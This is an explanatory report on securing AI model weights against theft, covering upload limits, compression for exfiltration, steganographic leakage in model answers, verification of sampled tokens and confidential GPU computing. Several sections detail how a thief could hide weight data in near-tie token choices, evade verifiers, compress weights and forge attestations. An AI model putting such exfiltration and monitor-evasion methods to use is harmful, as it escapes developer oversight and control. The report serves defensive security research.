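A rival may gain more from learning how a developer trains its models than from stealing one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights". It includes model designs, training methods, and techniques that make a finished model faster or more capable. The table compares these insights with stolen weights and distillation.

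| What a rival obtains | What the rival can do | What the rival still needs | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Run and modify one model almost immediately | GPUs and software to run it | Very little |
| Stolen insights | Improve several generations of its own models | Data, engineers and computing power for training | Very little, except develop better methods |
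| Answers for distillation | Improve a model it already has | A capable model and computing power for training | Block further access, but not recover the answers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single model, because a rival can reuse them. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had stolen this method before its publication could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful, although the theft would not have given it a working model.

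Insights are also harder to guard than weights, because weights are large files that a developer can keep on a few secured servers, while an insight may be a few sentences that many employees know. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways insights could leak or be stolen, many of which require no malware. They drew partly on the judgement of 20 experts, so the list does not measure how often such leaks or thefts happen.

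This supports the sceptics' view that protecting weights alone would not preserve a developer's lead. But a research insight is useful only to someone with the means to apply it. DeepSeek, which became known for training a competitive model cheaply, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A criminal group that stole a training method could sell it but would struggle to use it.

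How much a theft of weights matters therefore depends partly on the thief. A rival developer with its own researchers and data centres might gain more from stolen methods, and could also use distillation. A criminal group or small intelligence service that can't train a leading model would gain more from the weights. Even developers who care most about protecting their methods have a reason to guard the weights, since a thief could work out some of those methods from them.

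## Can limits on outgoing traffic keep stolen weights from leaving?

A limit on outgoing traffic can stretch a theft of weights from hours to months, which gives the developer time to notice it. The limit can't rule out theft, because a server that runs a model has to send answers to users, and an intruder can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Thieves can also send less data by compressing the weights far more than an ordinary user of the model would accept.

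### How long a transfer takes

The time needed to copy a model out depends on its size and on the rate at which the thief can send data:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A byte is eight bits, so a 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes about 93 days. If the thief first compresses the model to a sixteenth of its size, the slower transfer takes about 5.8 days.

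Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits*, argued that limiting the total data inference servers upload could protect model weights because they are so large. A developer might be able to set the limit so low that an intruder in full control of the servers could not get the weights out, while customers still received their answers. The limit would not protect something as small as a file of passwords.

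Whether such limits work depends on how much data the servers normally send. If a developer's servers sent out a thousand times the size of its model every day, stolen weights would be hard to notice in that traffic, and any cap low enough to stop the theft would be too strict for customers. A reply in the comments on Greenblatt's post says it is reasonably likely that the total data sent out from a developer's most capable model is similar in size to its weights, and that the method depends on this. Developers don't usually publish these figures, so outsiders can't easily check.

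### Why one limit has to cover every server

Separate limits on each server would achieve little. A thief who controlled 10,000 servers could send a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Each part of a 1 TB model would be 100 megabytes. Even if every server could send only 1 megabit per second, the whole model could be sent in about 13 minutes. The developer therefore has to cap the total traffic from all the machines that hold the weights.

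The limit also has to count the total data sent over weeks or months, because attackers often split stolen data into small pieces to get past limits on the size of a single transfer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists malware that sends 27 characters at a time and a group that split its archives to get under a 5-megabyte limit.

Small leaks add up quickly on a popular service. One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined a 0.64 TB model and a leak of 128 bytes, about one long sentence, in each user session. Stealing all the weights would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but only about five months at a billion sessions a month.

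### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that hold model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits egress bandwidth controls. Trying to send a model out quickly causes unusually heavy traffic, which security systems can detect and block. If a thief keeps the traffic low instead, the theft takes longer and there are more chances to discover it.

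Anthropic described the controls as preliminary and, unlike most measures it introduced alongside them, experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights out before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. Anthropic gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot apply the formula above to it.

To restrict outgoing data, Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which was a side benefit of the work. The company also sees the controls as preparation for keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, a stricter step that may become necessary. Anthropic's shorter announcement lists the egress controls among the measures the company meant to keep improving.

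The protections as a whole were not designed to stop state hackers who target the company specifically, or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. These two groups are probably the best able to steal weights slowly and carefully.

### Compressing weights in order to steal them

Operators already compress models to save memory, but they need the compressed model to run quickly, thousands of times a day, which limits how much they can compress it. A thief can compress the model further, because it has to be rebuilt only once, after the theft, and the rebuilding can take days of computing. The thief can also repair some of the damage from compression by training the rebuilt model a little more.

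*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much a thief gains from this freedom. The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and found a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. They replaced each group with the number of the most similar codebook entry. They could then repeat the process on the difference between the original and the replacement, up to four times in all. To rebuild the model, they looked up the entries for each group, added them together and trained the result on ordinary text and on examples of instructions and answers.

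The table shows results for two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family. MMLU tests general knowledge with four choices per question, so guessing gives about 25%. AQLM is a leading method of compressing models for everyday use.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score, method for theft | MMLU score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% | 56.5% |
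| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 60.3% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 34.0% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The researchers describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used a billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of what Qwen's developers had used to train the model. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge in the rebuilt model must have survived the compression.

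MMLU scores understate the damage, however. On ordinary web text, the model rebuilt at 1.15 bits gave the correct next token, on average, only about two-thirds of the probability that the original gave it.

The larger model did much worse, losing 5 points at 5-fold compression and 22 points at 11-fold. At the mildest setting, the special method was no better than AQLM. The larger model's repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so more training might have recovered some of the loss, but this wasn't tested.

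The researchers nevertheless expect large models to be easier to compress, and suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The weights rebuilt after that much compression differed little from the originals, but the researchers did not test the rebuilt model, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The experiments on working models support compression of roughly 5- to 14-fold with a modest loss of quality. Claims of 100-fold or more are a guess about much larger models.

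### Transfer times under the paper's assumptions

The compression paper also estimates how long it would take to steal a model about the size that outsiders attribute to GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. The thief controls the server but can send data out only by hiding it in answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days is:

days = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data)

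The researchers assume 100 million daily users, a thief with up to 200,000 accounts (0.2% of that number), and hidden data in up to a tenth of the output. They compress the weights 32-fold, to half a bit per parameter. The table shows how long the theft would take at these upper limits.

| What each account receives per day | Without compression | After 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
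| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The researchers also assume a fixed 0.1% chance each day that the developer discovers the theft. For text alone, compression would then raise the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2% to 83%.

These conditions favour the thief. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, every time in the table would be a hundred times longer, and the compressed model would take about 51 years to leave through text. The small Qwen model lost 8 points even at slightly less than 32-fold compression. A fixed chance of discovery is also unrealistic, since a thief is presumably easier to notice when sending more data or running a large compression job on the victim's server.

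The type of output matters even more than compression. A single image a day shortens the time needed to steal the weights about 50-fold, because an image file is so much larger than ten pages of text. The researchers suggest running the language model on servers that send out only text, and producing images, audio and video on other machines outside the protected network. The limit on the protected servers can then stay tight, because they never need to send large files.

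### Changing the weights to frustrate a thief

The same paper tests three ways of altering the weights. Training a model so that its weights are less alike, and therefore harder to compress, increased the resources needed for compression by only 3 to 10%.

Another defence changes the weights every few minutes without changing what the model does. Some parts of a language model use two tables of weights, W_Q and W_K, only in combination. A server can transform both with a matrix O in such a way that the changes cancel out:

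(O⁻ᵀ W_Q)ᵀ (O W_K) = W_Qᵀ W_K

If a thief copies one piece of the weights today and another tomorrow, the pieces won't fit together. But the product on the right stays the same, and the thief can use it to convert all the pieces to a common form with standard mathematics. In tests, this method recovered useful weights for one layer after a few dozen steps of training. Recovering all the layers at once proved much harder, so the defence might still delay a thief somewhat.

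The researchers were most hopeful about watermarks. They hid a 128-bit label in one layer of the model to record when and where that copy was running. Adding the label took a tenth of a second, and it was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, a watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the developer can read it only by examining the stolen weights, which a careful thief would never show anyone. The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the label, or report whether it survives their own compression method.

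### Sending smaller answers

A developer can also compress the answers. If customers' answers take up less space, the cap on outgoing traffic can be lower.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's text output can be compressed. Ordinary compression software reduces text to about a third of its size. A language model can reduce it to about a tenth, because it predicts which words are likely and uses very few bits for those. When the researchers also asked a model to rewrite its answer more briefly, the text shrank to 3 to 4% of its original size. Compressing outgoing text that much would allow a cap 25 to 30 times lower, which would cancel most of the advantage a thief gains from compressing the weights 32-fold.

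Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model generates a draft answer and ten yes-or-no questions about it, which a large model answers. Only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave the protected network, because the large model's server can run its own copy of the small model to generate the same questions. With these answers, the small model solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that otherwise only the larger models could solve, depending on the test.

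Most of that improvement probably did not come from the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the tests and better on two. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, it recovered 19% alone and 23% with the large model's help. Shorter rewrites look practical for some services, but ten bits cannot replace a leading model's full answer.

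### Hiding data in ordinary answers

Even a very low cap on outgoing traffic has to let some answers through, and a compromised server can hide stolen data in them. Suppose a model has written "The weather today will be" and gives the words "warm" and "mild" about the same probability of coming next. The server can choose "warm" to send a 0 and "mild" to send a 1. An accomplice with an ordinary account can then collect the bits from sentences that look normal. Hiding a message in harmless-looking material is called steganography.

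The accomplice has to know roughly which words the model was choosing between. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the accomplice could estimate these with a smaller model, which the thief had either stolen earlier or trained to imitate the large one. Simple filters would not catch the message because they look for long strings of digits or improbable text, and a thief who picks only likely words produces neither.

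### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

The defence that Rinberg and colleagues propose relies on the fact that a model's apparently random choices are repeatable. A model gives every possible next token a score. The server then draws random numbers to choose among them, so that answers vary. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. vLLM, the inference server they tested, uses this rule:

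chosen token = the token with the largest value of (score ÷ T + g)

T is a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and g is a random number that the seed determines for each token. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the server should always choose the same token. A server that chooses tokens to carry a message will sometimes have to choose a different one.

To check for this, the developer records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server samples these records at random and recomputes which token the rule should have chosen at each position. The server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer again.

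The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one such answer, though the server may not detect the hidden data in it.

### Allowing for harmless differences

Uncompromised servers don't always pick the same tokens when they repeat a computation. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a GPU, the order depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the server picks.

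Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. The answers diverged at about 5% of the points the researchers compared. When they ran a Llama model on their own equipment, the answers diverged at only 0.2% of the points, which suggests that busy shared servers cause most of the variation.

The verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as theft. Instead, it estimates how likely small numerical errors were to produce the token that the server sent, and accepts the token if this likelihood is above a threshold. A thief who wants to avoid detection can then use only the tokens that the verifier would accept. This gives an upper limit on the hidden data at each position:

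hidden bits ≤ log₂(number of tokens the verifier would accept)

At a position where only one token is acceptable, the thief can send no data. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and eight allow three. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those positions had two, an answer could carry about 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 bits if the thief could send any token.

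### The measured slowdown and the false alarms

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the verifier cut the amount of data a thief could send out to less than 0.5% of the maximum. In their example, a developer sends out 1 TB of answers a day. At that volume, a thief would need more than 200 days to send out a 1 TB model, instead of one day.

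The comparison overstates how much the verifier helps. To steal the weights in one day, the thief would have to replace every answer with raw data, and customers would notice at once. A thief who hides data in readable text is much slower even without the verifier, so the verifier would slow them by less than 200-fold.

The 200-day estimate could also be far too long or far too short. Rinberg and colleagues assume that no one can compress the weights, but 16-fold compression would cut the 200 days to about 12. They also assume that the thief can read every answer that leaves the company. If the thief's accounts received only 0.2% of the answers, as in the compression paper, even the compressed model would take about 17 years to steal. Limits on the number of fake accounts may therefore protect the weights as much as the verifier does.

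The paper gives two different false-alarm rates, below 1% of tokens in its summary and 0.01% in its introduction. The difference matters because an answer contains hundreds of tokens. If false alarms were spread evenly, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01%, but nearly all would at 1%, which is more than a security team could investigate.

### What the verifier has to be able to trust

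The limit on hidden data holds only under several assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues set out. One is that the verifier is honest. But the verifier needs its own copy of the weights, and an intruder who has taken over the inference servers will probably try to take it over too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it simple code, separate staff and perhaps protected hardware. It can also be slow and needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so a very tight limit on its outgoing traffic is practical.

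The records must be complete and accurate. If an intruder could send an answer without recording it, or record a different answer from the one the customer received, the verifier would find nothing wrong. The intruder must also be unable to choose the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will check. An intruder who controls the seeds can try many of them until the model, running normally, produces an answer that contains the bits they want to send out.

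The method covers only the content of answers. An intruder could still send data by varying the delay between tokens, copy the weights from a backup, or walk out with a disk. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the developer has blocked these routes by other means. They tested ordinary text generation, but many services use a faster technique in which a small model drafts the text and a large one checks it. Some versions accept any of several tokens at the same position, which would leave more room for hidden data.

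### Catching a patient thief

Two later papers tested the idea against more capable attackers. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that a thief can double the capacity for hidden data by sending the model specially designed prompts, which would reduce the slowdown from 200-fold to about 100-fold. Besides controlling the server, the thief has to send some of the prompts, which is easy to do with an ordinary account.

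In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) examined the false alarms. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The researchers first tested a simple rule that raises an alarm as soon as the verifier classes a single token as dangerous. At least 98% of simulated runs of 250 honest answers set off a false alarm. The rule also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, because that thief's tokens were all fairly likely and never reached the dangerous class. Rinberg and colleagues had left developers to decide how to combine the results for many tokens, and had not recommended this rule.

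The new method gathers weak evidence from many answers. It begins by measuring how often honest answers contain a mismatch that was not a near-tie, and takes a cautious upper estimate of this rate, q. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the method multiplies it by:

factor = 1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The method uses only earlier answers to set λ, which controls how strongly it reacts. Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If mismatches occur in 10% of answers, as expected, the average factor is exactly 1, so evidence doesn't tend to build up when traffic is honest.

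The researchers ran seven versions of this calculation, each with a different definition of a near-tie, and raised an alarm when the average reached 200. With these settings, the chance that honest traffic ever causes an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee depends on customers' prompts and the server's software staying similar to those in the original measurements. If either changes, the developer may have to measure again.

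The method caught every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. A thief who knows the seed can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. The table shows how often the method caught such a thief within 250 answers.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Runs in which the method caught the thief |
|---|---|---|
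| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The test almost always failed on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers contain more mismatches, making a thief harder to detect. Both models are divided into many specialised parts and use only some of them for each token. Small numerical errors might change which parts the model uses, and so have larger effects. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they compared only four models. A test using more than 250 answers might also have caught some of the thieves that this one missed.

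Leaking a few hundredths of a bit per token is a very slow way to steal a whole model, but it is enough to steal a small secret such as an encryption key. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key could leave in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Rinberg and colleagues describe how a thief might use such a key. Developers usually encrypt their backups, but a thief who copied an encrypted backup from a less protected system would then need to get only the key past the traffic limit.

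## Can weights stay secret when the machine running them is compromised?

Weights can stay secret on a compromised machine if its hardware keeps them out of reach of the operating system and any malware there. Current NVIDIA GPUs can do this with little loss of speed when running suitable software. The protection fails if the attacker breaks into the inference server software. Researchers with physical access to a server have also bypassed it, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

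### Why encrypted files are not enough

An operator can encrypt weight files on disk and the connections they travel over, but a model can't normally run on encrypted weights, because each step of the computation multiplies them by other numbers and the processor needs the actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but it is not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models require, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, now calls itself Irregular.)

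An ordinary inference server decrypts the weights as it loads them. Malware with full control of the machine can read the weights from memory or take the decryption key when the server uses it.

### How a protected server gets the key

Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Other software cannot read the area's memory, even with administrator rights, and debugging tools do not work inside it. On an AI server, the area usually consists of one or more GPUs and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one.

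The model's owner first encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management service. The owner also approves a particular version of the software that will run the model and records its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.

When the server starts, its main processor creates the virtual machine and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The GPU checks and measures its own startup software, then opens an encrypted connection to its driver in the virtual machine.

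Next, the hardware produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of the software and settings it is running. The GPU signs its part with a private key that NVIDIA builds into the chip during manufacture and that no software can read, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. A checking service compares the evidence from the processor and GPU with known good values.

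The virtual machine also creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in the evidence. If the evidence satisfies the owner's policy, the key service encrypts the key for the weights with this public key and sends it back. Only the virtual machine can decrypt it. The virtual machine's traffic passes through the host, so malware there may handle these messages, but it can't read the key for the weights.

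The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights. It encrypts them again to send them to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. Jain and colleagues explain that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory and that the GPU protects them by blocking access, because encrypting the memory would slow every read. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, instead describe the weights as encrypted there. Whether the memory is encrypted matters mainly for someone who can attach instruments to the GPU.

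### Who controls the key

A key service run by the cloud company that hosts the model is convenient, but it gives intruders a way to bypass the hardware protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account at the cloud company. Without attacking the protected area, the intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the key service's policy and has the service decrypt the weights. Malware on AI servers already collects cloud credentials, though few of these would give an intruder such wide powers.

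The owner can instead run the key service on a separate machine, so that someone who steals a cloud account does not control the policy. The owner then has to build a service that guards its keys well and checks attestations correctly, which is difficult. A third option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but some protected areas have no permanent storage for the key.

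They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load a particularly risky model. An intruder would then have fewer chances to misuse the service, but a crashed server could not restart until it was back online.

### What an intruder can still do

Malware in the host system or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, should not be able to read the weights, but it can still cut off the model's service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that confidential computing does not protect against denial of service, because whoever operates the host can turn it off, block its network or refuse to start the virtual machine. Ransomware such as ENCFORGE could also encrypt the weight files again, so that the owner's key alone would no longer open them.

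A flaw in the inference server is more dangerous to secrecy because the server runs inside the protected area and accepts requests from outside. If a request can make the server run an attacker's code, that code runs alongside the decrypted weights, and the hardware does not stop it. The attacker must then get the weights past any limit on outgoing traffic.

Attestation can't prevent this, since it shows only that the approved software is running, not that the software is safe. If an operator had built one of the poisoned LiteLLM packages into an approved virtual machine, the measurement would have matched. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend using as few outside components as possible and letting every party inspect the source code. They also recommend a build process that always produces the same file from the same code, so several parties can build the program separately and compare results.

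Owners also have to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an intruder who controls the host could start a version with a known flaw, let it obtain the key, and then exploit the flaw. An intruder could also steal the key if the key service accepts a virtual machine in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect the machine's memory.

Some information leaks even when the protections work as intended. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI developer's protected hosting service, warns that an observer can still see the timing and size of requests and which model they go to.

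### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with protection on. In its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model, protection reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. The average loss was 3.9%, and only two of the 14 combinations reached 98% of normal output.

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared protected and unprotected runs on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The results depended heavily on the software and the task.

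| Task | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering on one GPU, with the standard version of the inference server SGLang | 34–39% |
| Answering on four GPUs, about 2,000 tokens per answer | 1.5% |
| Answering on eight GPUs, about 2,000 tokens per answer | 3% |
| Answering on eight GPUs, about 250 tokens per answer | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, at 16 bits per number | 10–13% |

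The GPU's own calculations are almost as fast as before. Much of the delay comes from the encrypted channel through which the main processor sends the GPU its instructions. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer, so:

extra time per step = number of instructions × 12 microseconds

In a test with vLLM, the processor sent about 185 instructions for each step, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling many instructions into one. In a simplified test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

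Encryption also slowed the links between GPUs by 10 to 18% in most tests. This affects training most, because it requires GPUs to exchange results constantly. Loading weights onto a GPU was about 15 times slower, at 3.5 instead of 51.6 gigabytes per second. For a 14-gigabyte model, that adds less than four seconds to a start that may already take more than a minute. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected virtual machine takes.

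Other measurements are less favourable. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that protection reduced output by 13 to 27% on two other NVIDIA systems, although the GPU's own calculations ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Tinfoil (2026) reports that the delay between tokens rose by about 1% with well-adapted software and by more than 100% when the server had few requests. It also reports an overhead of 18 to 32% for training.

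All of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, but the companies agree that the losses come mainly from moving data and instructions. An operator with unsuitable software could lose a third of its capacity, but better software should recover most of that.

Very large models are harder to protect. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs together, and Jain and colleagues say the newer Vera Rubin system extends protection to a full rack of GPUs. The protection does not cover the network between racks. It also blocks the usual method of sending data directly between GPUs in different servers, so the data must take a slower route through the main processors. None of these studies measured the effect on a model spread over many racks.

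### Attacks that malware could make

Intel and AMD designed their protected virtual machines to withstand a malicious hypervisor, but researchers have repeatedly found gaps. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. CacheWarp, in 2023, was the first software-only attack to defeat the tampering protection in AMD's SEV-SNP. The Heckler and TDXdown attacks on Intel's TDX followed in 2024. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. An attacker could exploit this weakness to load malicious microcode beneath SEV-SNP's protection.

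HyperTheft, from 2024, comes closest of these to stealing a model. The attackers extracted weights by watching encrypted memory. They could not read its contents, but the same value in the same place always had the same encrypted form, so the changes revealed information about the weights. AMD's newest server processors can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which stops malware from using this method.

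An intruder could try such attacks over a network after taking control of the host. Manufacturers treat them as flaws and can often fix them with updates. An owner can then set the key service to refuse machines without the updates. This works only for flaws the manufacturer knows about.

Less is known about the GPU's side of the protection. NVIDIA has published some of the software, but most of the system is closed, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to piece together how it works before examining its security. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. Because so much of the design is closed, a lack of published attacks would be weak evidence that it is secure. The 2026 Rowhammer attacks on the A6000 don't show whether it is secure either, because that card is older than NVIDIA's confidential computing.

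### Attacks that need physical access

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the main processor and a memory module. Some of these attacks target SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
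| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Data from SGX, and a way to fake AMD attestations |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

*TEE.fail* matters most for current AI servers because they generally use DDR5, the newer type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the interposer for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000.

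They also needed control of the server's operating system. Their equipment could watch only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They then made the processor fetch the data from memory instead of using its internal copy.

The attack exploits the same weakness in memory encryption as HyperTheft. When Intel's software signs an attestation, it fills a table with numbers and then looks some of them up. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry and matched these records to the entries the software looked up. Each match gave them part of a secret number from which they could calculate the signing key, and they needed to observe only one signature.

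With a key from a fully updated machine, the researchers could sign false attestations for any computer. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from another machine as their own. They used this to run a language-model application without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks.

An attacker could trick a key service that relied on these attestations into sending the key for the weights to an unprotected machine, where the attacker could read everything. The researchers did not steal a model's weights or read a protected GPU's memory.

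Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks. Neither plans a fix, according to SC Media. Intel has also said it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. Chuang and colleagues don't report a reply from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA's documentation lists physical attacks among those confidential computing does not prevent.

### Using a stolen attestation key from a distance

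The attacker may not need physical access to the victim's server. They could buy their own server, extract its attestation key and use it to sign false evidence. To steal a model this way, they would also need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service. An intruder in the developer's network might have both, so a physical attack on a purchased server could help malware steal the developer's weights.

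An owner can guard against this by accepting attestations only from listed processors in known data centres. That is practical for a developer that runs its models on a fixed set of machines. It is harder for the blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues studied, because anyone can join them with their own hardware, though several are introducing such checks.

Physical access also matters for plans to put closed models on customers' premises. NVIDIA proposes a design in which a customer runs a developer's model on its own machines while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. The customer would have physical access to those machines, and the manufacturers' promises don't cover attackers with physical access. The developer would therefore have to trust the customer's staff and building security as well as the hardware.

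### Scattering weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues' CloakLM software makes weights harder to reassemble if someone copies the contents of GPU memory. It is meant for a developer who trusts the server running the model but not the equipment around it. The attacker might control another computer or GPU in the same data centre, or have attached a device to the connection between processor and GPU.

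An inference server normally stores the weights in long, continuous stretches of memory, in the same order as the model's layers. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across separate 2-megabyte blocks. The GPU keeps a record of where each block is, so the model still works. CloakLM also fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

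In one test, the researchers copied the GPU's memory and tried different orders of its pieces until the rebuilt model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they could not recover even 64 megabytes in the same time. If all the blocks are separate, the number of possible orders is:

orders = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1

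Here n is the number of blocks. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 blocks, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, far too many to try.

The researchers also tested an attack that records traffic between the processor and GPU. They simulated the recording device in software and used a small image classifier instead of a language model. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt the classifier exactly, and the copy was about 90% accurate. Changing the order of the layers reduced the copy's accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories.

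CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers in normal use. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model. Scattering the blocks took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and an operator can repeat it periodically with little effect on speed. The extra traffic is a weak defence by itself, because copying 48 gigabytes still took only a little over eight minutes, compared with 45 seconds without it.

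CloakLM rearranges blocks of the weights but does not encrypt them. An attacker who copied the blocks and obtained the record of their positions at that time could reconstruct the complete model, even if the blocks were rearranged later. Malware with full control of the server could read this record or take the weights directly from the inference server.

A more skilled attacker might not need the record. Jain and colleagues' attack tested whole arrangements of blocks, but an attacker could instead try to identify each block by its contents. This could be easiest for a private model fine-tuned from a public one, because many of its blocks would probably resemble the public model's. The researchers did not test this approach.

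## How strong is the protection that AI developers promise, and have they reached it?

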